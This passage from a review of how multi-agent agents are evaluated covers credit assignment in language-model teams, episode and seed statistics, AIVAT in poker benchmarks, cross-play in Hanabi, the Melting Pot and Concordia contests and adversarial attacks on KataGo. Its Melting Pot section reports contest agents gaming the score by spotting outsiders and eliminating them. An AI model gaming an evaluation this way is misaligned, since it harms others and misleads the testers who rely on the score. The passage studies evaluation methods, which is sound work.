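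Return alone would have given the wrong impression of some of these agents. Those trained with three of the algorithms, including MAPPO, earned more than random agents because they had learned to open their own doors for individual rewards. They had also become worse at the cooperation that earned the larger reward.

Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open made no real difference. Giving them a record of their own last action did help, because it let an agent connect the shared reward with having dropped the key earlier. Even then, the only agents that improved were those trained with a basic policy-gradient method, which directly strengthens actions that preceded reward. They opened both doors much more often than random agents, but very inconsistently. Malenfant and Richards made the results steadier by adding to the learning rule a term that corrects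 for changes in the other agent's policy. The results were steadiest when the agent estimated this term from its own policy.

These experiments are about how agents learn. A tester has an advantage over a learning agent, because a full log of the episode records who dropped the key. But the tester can't tell from the log alone which events mattered, so they still have to think of comparing A with an agent that keeps the key.

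### The cost of assigning credit in teams of language models

Exact Shapley values require the result of every possible group of agents, which means 7 groups for three agents, 1,023 for ten and more than a million for twenty. Difference rewards require one result for the full team and one without each agent, so only 4, 11 and 21 results for the same team sizes. If the results are partly random, the tester has to repeat every run. A common shortcut for Shapley values is to average each agent's contribution over a random sample of the orders in which agents could join the team.

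Repeated runs are a particular problem with language models because each run costs money and removing one agent changes the text that all later agents read. Those agents may then respond differently for reasons that have little to do with the missing agent's work. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) estimates credit by removing agents from the sequence of decisions and measuring the change in performance. It uses these estimates to train teams in which a planning model directs other models that use tools.

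*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) assigns credit without new runs. A language model reads the record of a single run and traces each part of the final answer back to the messages it came from. Suppose agent B finds the key evidence, C rewrites it, and E writes the answer directly from B's version. B and E each get half the credit, and C gets none because the answer didn't need the rewritten version.

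They compared this method with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions, each answered by a team of three agents. Rank agreement in the table is 1 if a method orders the agents exactly as the Shapley values do.

| Method | Model calls per question | Rank agreement with exact Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 95.9 | 1 |
| Removing each agent in turn | 54.8 | 0.575 |
| Asking a language model to judge overall | 13.7 | 0.479 |
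| Tracing a single run | 13.7 | 0.814 |

Removing each agent in turn is the same method as the difference reward. It did much worse than tracing and took four times as much compute. Jiang and colleagues point out that when two agents supply the same critical information, as with the two clearers, this method underestimates both agents' contributions.

However, the comparison favours the tracing method because the three agents worked on separate parts of the question and didn't influence one another. Jiang and colleagues built the task this way so that tracing should, in theory, give the exact Shapley values. Even so, it sometimes missed one of two routes to the same result, so redundancy can cause errors with this method too.

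The researchers had no exact values to compare with for teams whose members build on each other's work, so they planted false information in one agent's output at a time and recorded how far the team's score fell. When the errors were moderate or strong, the ranking of agents by the fall in score agreed well with their ranking by credit. The average correlation was 0.87 over four kinds of task. The exceptions included agents that contributed little to a good answer but were placed where they could ruin it.

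## How many episodes does it take to tell skill from luck?

Every score so far comes from a limited number of episodes, and rerunning them would probably give a different score. Chance affects the score in four ways. The environment may deal cards or scatter food at random. The tester may draw opponents or partners at random, so one agent may get easier ones than another. The agent may randomise its own actions, as a poker player does to make its bluffs unpredictable. If the agent learned its policy, chance also affected its training, through the network's random starting values and the agent's early random actions. A program generates its random numbers from a starting number called the seed, so researchers often say "five seeds" to mean five separate training runs.

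If the returns of n independent episodes have a standard deviation s, the standard error of their average is

SE = s / √n

The interval within 1.96 standard errors of the average return contains the true expected return about 95% of the time. Halving its width takes four times as many episodes.

For a win rate p, s is √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.5 when p is 50%. At that win rate, an interval of plus or minus 5 points needs 1.96² × 0.25 / 0.05², or about 384 episodes, and plus or minus 1 point needs about 9,600. If two agents each play their own 384 episodes, the interval for the difference between their win rates is wider, at about plus or minus 7 points.

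These figures assume that the episodes are independent. If two chess programs never randomise, all their games with the same colours are identical, so 384 such games give no more information than one. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports tournaments between language models in chess, poker and the party game Werewolf. Each pair of models played 40 games of chess, 20 with each colour, but the models all favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence. The researchers therefore ran a second tournament that started from 20 different openings, and the ranking hardly changed.

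Poker needs far more episodes than chess because a few big pots dominate the results. In *AIVAT*, Burch, Schmid and colleagues (2016) measured a standard deviation of 26 chips per hand in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, or 13 big blinds (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). A strong professional wins about 5 big blinds per 100 hands, and measuring a win rate to within that amount would take about 260,000 hands. In 2015 the program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals and lost by more than 9 big blinds per 100 hands. That is a large margin for poker, but the result was only borderline statistically significant.

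### Why a training method needs several runs

More episodes from one trained agent give a better estimate of that agent's return, but they can't show how the training method would do if someone used it again. If a tester trains R agents and runs each for n episodes, the variance of the overall average is

σ²(runs)/R + σ²(episodes)/(R·n)

Suppose the agents' true win rates vary with a standard deviation of 10 points from one training run to the next. Testing one agent for 10,000 episodes still leaves a standard error of 10 points in the estimate of the method's average win rate. Testing 25 agents for 400 episodes each, the same total, reduces it to about 2 points.

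The same algorithm can score very differently from one training run to the next. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks with PPO, a standard algorithm. On the pendulum-swingup task, about 30% of the runs failed. At that rate, a researcher who trained five agents would have a 17% chance of seeing no failures. Researchers often use five runs. Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020), for example, used five to compare nine algorithms on 25 tasks in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*.

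Reusing the same seeds does not solve this. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) that a fixed seed does not show how a method would perform with other seeds, and may favor one algorithm over another. A fixed seed may not even reproduce the original run, because some calculations on graphics chips vary slightly each time.

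### The interquartile mean and what it trims away

Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 100 times on 26 Atari games, then checked how much the published summary scores would change with fewer runs. Papers usually reported the median score across games, based on three to ten runs. Estimating that median precisely took about 50 to 100 runs, and few researchers have the computing resources for that many.

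Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the scores from all runs and tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. A single extreme score can't distort it as it can an ordinary mean, and it varies less than the median. To show the uncertainty, they add an interval calculated with the bootstrap. This method draws a new set of runs at random from the actual ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates the interquartile mean. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The runs are drawn separately within each task, so every task keeps its number of runs. In their tests, this worked well with ten runs per task, but with three the intervals were too narrow.

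Trimming is risky when failures are rare but serious. Suppose a method scores 90 in 16 of 20 runs and 0 in the other four. Its mean is 72, but its interquartile mean is 90, because all four failures fall in the lowest quarter of runs, which is discarded. By interquartile mean, it would rank above a method that scores 85 every time. At PPO's 30% failure rate on pendulum-swingup, trimming would discard 25 of every 30 failed runs.

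A narrow interval doesn't reveal the failures either. It shows how precisely the researcher knows the average, and it shrinks as runs accumulate, however much they differ. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest instead reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of runs, as a share of the possible score. Over 21 tasks, this range averaged 29% for PPO and 12% for TD-MPC, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment and plans with it. With only five runs, the percentiles are rough, so plotting every run may be more informative.

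Language models need the same check. Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on the repaired version of ComtradeBench, the trade-records test in which a script had nearly tied with Claude. GPT-4o ranked fifth by average score but got 0 in its worst case, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 never scored below 0.787.

### Picking the best of many

Suppose 20 equally skilled agents, each with a true win rate of 50%, play 100 episodes apiece. The standard error of each result is 5 percentage points. The best of the 20 will on average show a win rate of about 59%, although it is no better than the others. With ten agents the expected best is about 58%, and with three it is 54%. An ordinary interval around the winner's score does not account for this selection. Running the winner again on new episodes and reporting only those results fixes the problem and takes little compute.

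Contests and papers often use the best of several results. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* describes a contest in multi-agent games, including Clean Up, that let each team enter up to three submissions and ranked the team by its best one. Papoudakis and colleagues tested each algorithm at 41 points during training and reported its average return at the best point. This inflates the score less than picking the best of 41 equally good agents would, because most early versions really are worse. They also reported the average over all 41 points.

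Using maximum scores can reverse a ranking. The published Atari scores for an algorithm called CURL were based on maximum scores. When Agarwal and colleagues evaluated an older algorithm, DER, the same way, it scored far higher than CURL. They concluded that DER had probably been better all along.

Choosing when to stop a test based on its results is also selection. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, simulated a poker leaderboard on which testers kept checking an ordinary 95% interval and stopped as soon as it favoured the new agent. When the new agent was no better, the testers still declared it better 61% of the time.

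### Giving both agents the same luck

If two agents face the same random events, much of the luck cancels out when the tester subtracts one return from the other. For returns X and Y,

Var(X − Y) = Var X + Var Y − 2 Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), is positive when the agents tend to do well in the same episodes. If both standard deviations are 13 and the correlation is 0.8, the variance of the difference falls from 338 to about 68, so the tester needs a fifth as many episodes. If the correlation is zero, pairing doesn't reduce the variance. Pairing can make the estimate of the difference between the agents more precise, but not the estimate of either agent's own average.

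In level-based foraging, a tester can reduce the effect of luck by running both agents with the same food layouts, role and partners. In poker, the players play each deal twice, swapping cards and seats in between. If A wins 30 chips with the stronger cards and B then wins 22 with them, A finishes 8 ahead, and neither has had better cards overall. Some luck remains because the two plays diverge once the agents act differently. The tester also has to calculate the confidence interval from the difference between the agents in each pair of plays, or the interval won't reflect the reduction in luck.

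The roles a model is assigned can also skew its win rate. Werewolf divides players into villagers and hidden werewolves. When Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro play all eight roles under the usual rules, the villagers won 73% of games. A model that was often assigned to be a villager would therefore win more often without being any better. They changed the rules, which lowered the villagers' win rate to 57%, and estimated each model's skill separately for each role.

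### Subtracting luck with AIVAT

AIVAT, the action-informed value assessment tool, estimates how much luck each event brought. It needs a value function, which can be any rule for estimating how much a situation is worth to the agent. At each chance event, AIVAT averages the estimates for all possible outcomes, weighted by their known probabilities, and subtracts the estimate for the actual outcome. It then adds the difference to the agent's actual return.

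Suppose a player is equally likely to get a strong or a weak card, wins 7 with the strong one and loses 5 with the weak one. Its expected return is 1. If the value function estimates +6 for the strong card and −6 for the weak one, the average estimate is 0, so the correction is −6 after a strong card and +6 after a weak one. The adjusted return is 1 either way, so a single hand is enough to find the expected return. If the estimates are less accurate, say +2 and −2, the adjusted returns are 5 and −3, which vary more but still average 1. Poor estimates make AIVAT less useful but don't bias it, because the corrections average zero whatever the estimates are.

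Burch and colleagues' main advance was to treat an agent's own random decisions the same way. If the tester knows that an agent bluffs a third of the time in some situation, whether it bluffs in a given hand is also luck. AIVAT also averages over the other private cards the agent could have held while taking the same public actions. It can't correct for the decisions of an agent whose probabilities are unknown.

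In Burch and colleagues' test of a million no-limit hands, correcting for the cards alone reduced the standard deviation from 26 chips to 21. Full AIVAT, with one player's strategy known, reduced it to 8. Because the number of hands needed depends on the square of the standard deviation, full AIVAT needs only about a tenth as many hands as uncorrected scores do. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports a larger reduction, with variance about 30 times lower, so 5,000 hands give as precise an estimate as 150,000 uncorrected hands. Playing all 150,000 would have cost between $10,500 and $45,000 for each leading language model, at the prices in the paper.

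The guarantee holds only if the tester chooses the value function without looking at the hands it will adjust. In *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) deliberately broke this rule, using 10,000 published hands between the program Pluribus and human professionals. By fitting the value function to those hands, they made every player appear to have won, or, with a different fit, to have lost. With a third fit, all 14 players appeared to win more than 200 big blinds per 100 hands, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses.

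The original analysis of Pluribus did not have this flaw. The program lost 7 big blinds per 100 hands in actual chips, with a standard error of 8.8, but its AIVAT estimate was a gain of 4.8, with a standard error of 2.5. That estimate makes a win probable, although its 95% interval just includes zero.

### Poker tournaments between language models

Luck can also change the sign of a language model's result. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) had each model play 5,000 hands against a superhuman poker program. They know its strategy, so AIVAT can correct for the program's decisions as well as for the cards. The table gives some of the results in big blinds per 100 hands.

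| Agent | Chips actually won | Adjusted by AIVAT |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra-high reasoning | −26.3 | −16.0 |
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | +29.1 | −17.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +20.9 | −20.4 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −190.2 | −189.7 |
| Always folds | −63.1 | −64.6 |

Measured by chips won, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 beat a superhuman opponent, and GPT-5.4 finished 55 big blinds per 100 hands ahead of GPT-5.3. After the adjustment, all three models lost to that opponent by similar amounts.

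To reduce the effect of luck, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used mirrored deals and had ten models play 20,000 hands per pair, or 900,000 in all. The 2025 PokerBattle tournament had only about 3,800 hands per model. With a standard deviation of 13 big blinds per hand, that gives a 95% confidence interval of about ±41 big blinds per 100 hands, which is wide enough to hide almost any difference between good players.

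The models in Game Arena could see the earlier hands of each 100-hand session and adapt to their opponent, so hands within a session weren't independent. The researchers therefore bootstrapped whole sessions. GPT-5.2 came first with 47 big blinds per 100 hands (interval 40 to 54). Second and third place remained uncertain even after 180,000 hands per model, with o3 at 30 (22 to 38) and Grok 4 at 27 (15 to 39). Every model played every other, so the results didn't depend on a lucky assignment of opponents. But Grok 4 had a winning record in only three of its nine pairings, and its average owed a lot to large wins over weak opponents.

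A test with a fixed number of hands uses more than necessary when one player is clearly better. Li and colleagues combine AIVAT with confidence sequences, which are intervals wide enough to stay valid however often the tester checks the results. In data from 15 language-model agents, AIVAT cut the variance by a median factor of 54. The fast version of their method typically reached a precision of half a big blind per hand after 57 hands, whereas without AIVAT no agent's results reached it in 4,000 to 5,000 hands. But half a big blind per hand is 50 big blinds per 100 hands, which is far too coarse to separate the leading models. The fast version is also approximate, and on the AIVAT-adjusted hands it missed the true value about 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%. The exact version needs at least 2,950 hands to reach a precision of even one big blind per hand if a hand can swing by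 200 big blinds.

### A precise score for an agent that waits

The agent that always folds has one of the most precise scores in Provost and colleagues' benchmark, with a 95% interval of about ±3.3 big blinds. It loses little more than the forced bets, so it beats GPT-5.4 Nano by 125 big blinds per 100 hands without looking at its cards. Playing more hands would make that lead more certain but wouldn't show that the agent is skilled at poker.

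Averaging removes only the luck that evens out over many episodes. If a Pommerman agent's opponents regularly blow themselves up, those wins are part of its expected return, and running more episodes makes the estimate of that return more precise. In the corridor, an agent that only waits gets exactly 1 in every episode with a partner that clears the rubble, so the standard error of its average return is zero.

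## Does the score survive new partners and opponents?

The waiter keeps its perfect record in the corridor only as long as its partner clears the rubble. Other agents rely on a partner's habits, such as always taking the left-hand door. Both kinds of agent should do badly with new partners, while an agent that can cope with whatever its partners do should keep most of its score.

The new partners have to be competent, though, because even an excellent robot in Pina and colleagues' warehouse delivers nothing when paired with an idle one. An agent can also pass the test without understanding its partners at all. For example, an agent that always clears the rubble scores at least 0.5 with any partner.

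### Cross-play

In cross-play, researchers train several agents separately with the same method and then pair them with one another. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* as an easy first check on whether agents could cooperate with people. Agents that can't cooperate with others trained by the same method are unlikely to cooperate with people.

Separately trained agents can fail together even when each is good with its own partner. Suppose one training run in the corridor ends with the left agent clearing and the right agent waiting, and a second run ends with the roles reversed. Each pair averages 0.75. If the tester swaps partners, one new pair has two clearers, which get 0.75 each, and the other has two waiters, which get nothing. The average falls by half, to 0.375, although no agent has become less able.

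Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual measure of this loss. Let J(i, j) be the expected return when an agent from run i takes the first seat and one from run j the second. For S training runs,

gap = (1/S) Σᵢ J(i, i) − (1/(S(S − 1))) Σ J(i, j), with the second sum over all pairs where i ≠ j

A large gap means the agents depend on conventions from their own training run. A small gap isn't enough by itself, because agents that never do anything have a gap of zero.

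The best-known results come from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. Together they build five stacks, one per colour, in order of rank, for a maximum of 25 points. Three misplayed cards end the game. A player can use a turn to give a hint, such as pointing out all the blue cards in a partner's hand. Hints are scarce, so players do much better if they agree on what a hint means beyond its literal content.

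Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of four versions of SAD, which was then the best reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi. Every pair of agents played 10,000 two-player games.

| Training method | Score with own training partner | Score in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

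The scores with familiar partners are almost the same, so nobody could have predicted from them that one method's agents would be nearly useless with strangers. Some of the failures came from private codes. One SAD agent hinted a particular colour to mean "discard your first card", which its new partner read as "play your second card". To prevent this, Hu and colleagues introduced other-play, which shuffles the colour names differently for each agent during training, so a code tied to one colour stops working. With card prediction, an agent also learns to predict which of its own cards it can play, which encourages it to rely on what it actually knows.

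A method that scores higher than another with familiar partners can score lower with new ones. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, agents trained with other-play scored 23.98 with their own partners and 17.36 in cross-play with new partners. Agents trained by the paper's own method to play without any conventions scored 20.52 with their own partners, about 3.5 points lower, but 20.41 in cross-play, about 3 points higher.

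Cross-play is still an easier test than playing with people. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to each play one game with a self-play agent and one with an other-play agent. The self-play agent had done comparatively well in cross-play, averaging 20.99 points with agents that differed only in their random seed, compared with 23.99 in self-play. With the humans it averaged 9.15, and 85% of its games ended early because of mistakes. The other-play agent averaged 15.75, scoring higher than the self-play agent on 15 of the 20 decks and lower on three. Human testers are expensive, so the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) provides substitute Hanabi agents trained on more than 100,000 human games.

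Agents trained from the same code with different seeds might also be too alike to count as strangers. Wolski and colleagues tested this by writing 22 variants of other-play for Yokai, a cooperative card game, and keeping the 11 whose agents played well with their own partners. Cross-play scores averaged 4.89 between agents from the same variant and 4.85 between agents from different variants. Pairing different seeds was therefore a fair substitute for pairing different programmers' work, at least for this method and game.

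### Brittle conventions

*Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that many agents with high returns have learned simple conventions that let them ignore most of what they see, instead of learning to work out the hidden state of the environment and predict what the others will do. In theory, agents with a partial view need both skills, and researchers tend to take high returns as a sign that agents have learned them.

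Their main experiment is a game of pure prediction. At each step, four agents each choose one of four actions and guess what the other three will choose. They share a reward for correct guesses. Each agent sees only its two neighbours' previous actions. The researchers trained agents with and without memory, as well as blind agents that received no observations, not even the time step. After training, they replaced two of the four agents with partners that follow a fixed cycle, repeating each action for a few steps before moving to the next.

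| Agents | Score with training partners | Score with two fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| With memory | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Blind, with memory | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Blind, without memory | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well as the others because all the agents had settled into a few regular actions that their teammates could count on. Even when agents could see, their actions depended only weakly on their observations or their memory.

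The scores with fixed partners are close to what guessing would produce. An agent that still predicts its one remaining teammate perfectly and guesses about the two newcomers is right half the time ((1 + ¼ + ¼)/3 = ½). So the old convention may well still work between the two agents that shared it, but not help them with anyone else.

Conventions are unusually attractive in this game because it contains nothing except the agents' own choices. Always doing the same thing is an excellent solution here and hardly a failure to reason. The evidence from ordinary benchmarks is more mixed. In MABrax, where each agent controls part of a simulated robot's body, blind agents earned a fair amount of reward on several tasks, and agents without memory outperformed those with it. On SMACv2, the version of the StarCraft benchmark with random starting positions, memory helped a lot.

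Hanabi fits the argument less well. Tessera and colleagues found that its agents' actions depended heavily on their observations, much more than in SMACv2, but Hanabi has some of the worst cross-play scores on record. Its agents pay close attention to their partners but interpret what they see through a private code. Detecting that code requires a new partner, because switching off an agent's sensors would only expose a team that ignores its observations.

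### The Melting Pot protocol

Cross-play pairs agents that all learned by the same method. Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games from Google DeepMind, instead tests agents with partners that someone else designed. The researcher trains a population of focal agents in a game, with unlimited practice. The tester then places some of them in scenarios that keep the game's physical rules but add background agents they have never encountered. The score is the focal agents' average return, excluding the background agents' returns.

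Most scenarios use one of two modes. In resident mode, focal agents are the majority and a few background agents visit them. In visitor mode, a few focal agents join a background majority. Clean Up, the game with the polluted river and the apple orchard, shows why a tester needs both. In one development scenario, focal agents visit an altruistic population, so an agent that never cleans can keep eating apples. In another, the focal agents are residents and the visitors free ride, so a population that never cleans would run out of apples.

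The designers made each kind of background agent behave in a particular way by training neural networks to pursue simple goals, such as cleaning or eating, and joining these behaviours with short scripts. One agent cleans the river only while others are cleaning. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, some agents cooperate until another player defects on them once, then retaliate for the rest of the episode.

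### The 2023 contest

*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition in which more than 100 teams signed up to train agents for four of these games: Clean Up, the prisoner's dilemma, a berry-growing game in which players disagree about which colour to plant, and a game about claiming territory. The organisers wanted to measure cooperative intelligence, which they defined as the ability to achieve one's goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and many kinds of partner.

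During development, 73 teams tested agents on 22 public scenarios. The final had 23 teams and 51 held-out scenarios. Each submission played 80 episodes per scenario, or 4,080 in all, and the organisers rescaled the scores so that 1.0 matched the best of their baseline agents. Eight teams scored above 1.0. Luck doesn't explain the result, because with so many episodes the teams' confidence intervals hardly overlapped. The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* also reports that the ranking held when the organisers used the interquartile mean instead.

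The winning entry was a set of hand-coded policies, one for each game, that used no learning. The team watched its agents play, found weaknesses and adjusted the policies. Trivedi and colleagues think this worked because the games' rules are fairly easy to understand, and that trained agents might do better than hand-coded ones in more complex games.

The winning policies also learned to tell teammates from background agents, a problem that the contest's design had unintentionally created. In the territory game, each focal agent began by turning around and firing the beam that players use to claim walls. A neighbour that didn't do the same had to be a background agent. The focal agents then avoided the background agents' line of fire, noted when one had just fired and couldn't fire again for a moment, and tried to get close enough to shoot it.

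In Clean Up, the focal agents used conditional waiting, with rules that fit in a few lines. They lined up along the western wall, and at step 35 the two nearest the water became cleaners while the rest only ate apples. One cleaner switched to eating once it had seen two other players in the water, and the other once it had seen three. If the background agents cleaned when they saw someone cleaning, a focal agent could start the work and then leave it to them.

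When focal agents earned high returns, the background agents often earned low ones, and the problem was worst among the hand-coded entries. Trivedi and colleagues describe one episode of the territory game in which two focal agents killed the only background agent and then shared the territory peacefully.

Held-out partners, which were meant to stop agents from exploiting the test, do catch agents that depend on a familiar partner. But the strategy "remove whoever doesn't give the signal" works on any stranger that can't defend itself, so it easily passes a test of generalisation. The focal agents were all copies of the same program and needed to recognise only one another. They also had no incentive in the score to spare the outsider. If two focal agents and an outsider share a territory worth 1 equally, the focal average is 1/3. If the focal agents eliminate the outsider, it rises to 1/2.

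The partners were also less new than "held-out" suggests. The organisers drew the final scenarios from the same distribution as the public ones, varying things such as the number of visitors. For ten days before the final, teams could also see their scores on 12 of the 51 scenarios and change their agents in response.

Trivedi and colleagues proposed that future contests rank teams on each game separately, because the top two teams had done very well on a few games and very badly on others. They also proposed making the scenarios more varied, using several measures of social welfare, and examining the background agents' returns.

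A welfare measure that adds up everyone's returns would not reveal the killing in the example with three agents, because the total is 1 whether they share the territory or two of them seize it. The worst-off agent's return, however, falls from a third to zero. The background agents' average return falls just as far, but a low average doesn't always count against the focal agents, since some scenarios contain aggressors and successful self-defence lowers an aggressor's return. It would be fairer to compare that average with what the same background agents earn when a reference agent takes the focal seats.

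### The Concordia contest

The next contest, held in late 2024, applied the idea to language models. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes the contest, which had 25 teams in its final evaluation. Agents wrote what they wanted to do in plain English, and a "game master", also a language model, decided what happened. The five settings had merchants haggling over fruit, friends trying to agree on a pub, workers deciding whether to strike, two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality show contestants playing a series of small dilemmas.

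Every team had to use the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so teams competed only on the code around it, for memory, calculation, prompts and so on. The organisers gave each agent a new character and life history, so a team couldn't write an agent for one role. They also tried to close the loophole from Melting Pot by designing most scenarios so that an agent could do well only by finding ways to benefit others as well as itself. Some scenarios had uncooperative partners, to catch agents that cooperate with anyone.

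On a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest possible scores in each scenario, the average agent got 0.426. Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the abilities they thought it required. Scores were 10 to 20 points lower in settings labelled as requiring persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed most from the baseline in persuasion, and the weakest agents were notably poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour. These estimates are rough, because there were only 14 held-out scenarios and most settings had several labels.

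The ranking of the top agents changed when their opponents changed. The organisers rated all the agents, then had five of the leaders and the baseline play one another. The agent that came first in the initial ratings, with an Elo rating of 1588, finished last of the six with 1433, behind the baseline. The agent that came fourth, with 1564, finished first with 1561. The initial gap between these two was small (24 Elo points correspond to an expected result of about 53%), but the final ratings give the former leader an expected result of only about 32% against the new one. A rating earned among 26 mostly weaker agents was a poor guide to how an agent would do among the strongest.

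Several teams also reported much higher scores during development than in the final. Smith and colleagues suspect that these teams had fitted their agents to the public scenarios, so the low scores may understate what such agents could do. Gemma 2, a small model even by 2024 standards, sometimes failed to write anything relevant. The contest is better evidence of how poorly scores transfer than of how well today's language models cooperate.

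### Opponents that look for a weakness

None of these background agents was looking for its partners' weaknesses. In a competitive game, a tester can train an opponent to find and exploit them. The best-known target of this kind of test is KataGo, a Go program much stronger than any human professional. Go players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture a group of their opponent's stones by surrounding it completely.

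Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary by having it repeatedly play a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. An early version got KataGo to pass too soon, which ended the game while the scoring rules still favoured the adversary. This worked mainly when KataGo did little or no searching ahead. A later version lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's groups, then surrounds the ring. KataGo rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Human experts learned this strategy and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

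The adversary plays Go badly. Human amateurs beat it, but it beats KataGo, which beats those same amateurs. Ranking players by their win rate against KataGo, a seemingly demanding test of Go skill, would therefore place the adversary above every professional.

It is less clear what the losses show about KataGo. Its wins against strong players who weren't trying this trick are still good evidence of skill, because weak players don't win such games. Testing against an adversary measures the worst result that somebody can force with enough practice against a fixed opponent. An average over ordinary opponents can hide a serious weakness if none of them happens to play the moves that expose it.

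*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) tested three defences. One added hand-made examples of the ring attack to KataGo's training. Another alternated between training new adversaries and training KataGo to beat them, and the third replaced KataGo's neural network with one of a different design. Some of these defences stopped known attacks, but none stopped an adversary newly trained against the defended program. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring attack.

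### Lack of practice or lack of ability?

However, agents that trained only with copies of themselves had no reason to learn how to play with unfamiliar partners or opponents, so failing with them may show a lack of practice rather than a lack of intelligence.

Hu and colleagues use a game with ten levers to show when failure with a stranger doesn't reflect a lack of ability. Two strangers each pull a lever, and they get 1 if they choose the same one. Nothing distinguishes the levers, so even the best pair can expect only 0.1. Now suppose one lever pays 0.9 instead of 1. Self-play agents still settle on one of the other nine, which earns them 1 with their own partner but an average of 1/9, or about 0.11, with a stranger. An agent that considered what a stranger might do would pull the 0.9 lever and earn 0.9 with anyone who reasoned the same way. Failure in the first game therefore shows nothing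 about ability, while failure in the second shows that the agent's policy doesn't take strangers into account, though perhaps only because its training never required it.

For Hanabi, the reply is largely right. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) kept a standard learning algorithm and changed only the bonus that agents receive during training for keeping their choices random. A larger bonus discourages arbitrary codes, which work only if both partners stick to them. After training, the agents always chose their most probable action.

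| Players | Small bonus: own partners | Small bonus: cross-play | Large bonus: own partners | Large bonus: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24.51 | 15.45 | 24.48 | 24.45 |
| 3 | 24.76 | 3.57 | 24.48 | 24.28 |
| 4 | 24.59 | 0.31 | 24.34 | 24.10 |
| 5 | 24.09 | 0.32 | 23.32 | 21.27 |

The four-player agents with the small bonus got almost nothing with strangers, but the same kind of network could learn to play with strangers nearly perfectly. Similarly, when Tessera and colleagues trained agents in the prediction game from the start beside two of the fixed partners, the agents with memory learned to work out the partners' cycles, while the blind ones failed. But suitable training isn't always this easy to find. In Yokai, Forkel and colleagues could close the gap only with a bonus so large that the agents no longer learned to play well.

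A poor cross-play score is weak evidence about what a learning method could achieve, but much better evidence that the particular agent tested can't currently cooperate with unfamiliar partners, whatever the reason. Anyone who wants to use that agent alongside people needs to know this.

Agents can learn to deal with strangers without meeting any, although the reply also implies that they can't. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. They asked language models to write programs that play cooperative games, told the models that the programs would have to work with unfamiliar partners, and let them revise the programs after test games in which a program could play only with itself. The table gives results for a kitchen in Overcooked V2, a successor to the cooking benchmark. Partners in this kitchen have to establish a convention during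 the episode.

| Source of the policy | Return with own partner | Return in cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play training | 194 | −30 |
| Other-play | 175 | −11 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 209 | 120 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 214 | 177 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 214 | 202 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 231 | 218 |

In the easiest version of Yokai that Chirra and colleagues tested, agents trained by ordinary self-play scored 7.5 with familiar partners and 1.6 with new ones (cross-play), while programs written by GPT-6 Astra scored 7.5 and 7.3. They report that more capable models generally wrote programs that cooperated better with new partners, although the table shows exceptions. This suggests that cooperating with new partners depends partly on general ability, not only on practice with them.

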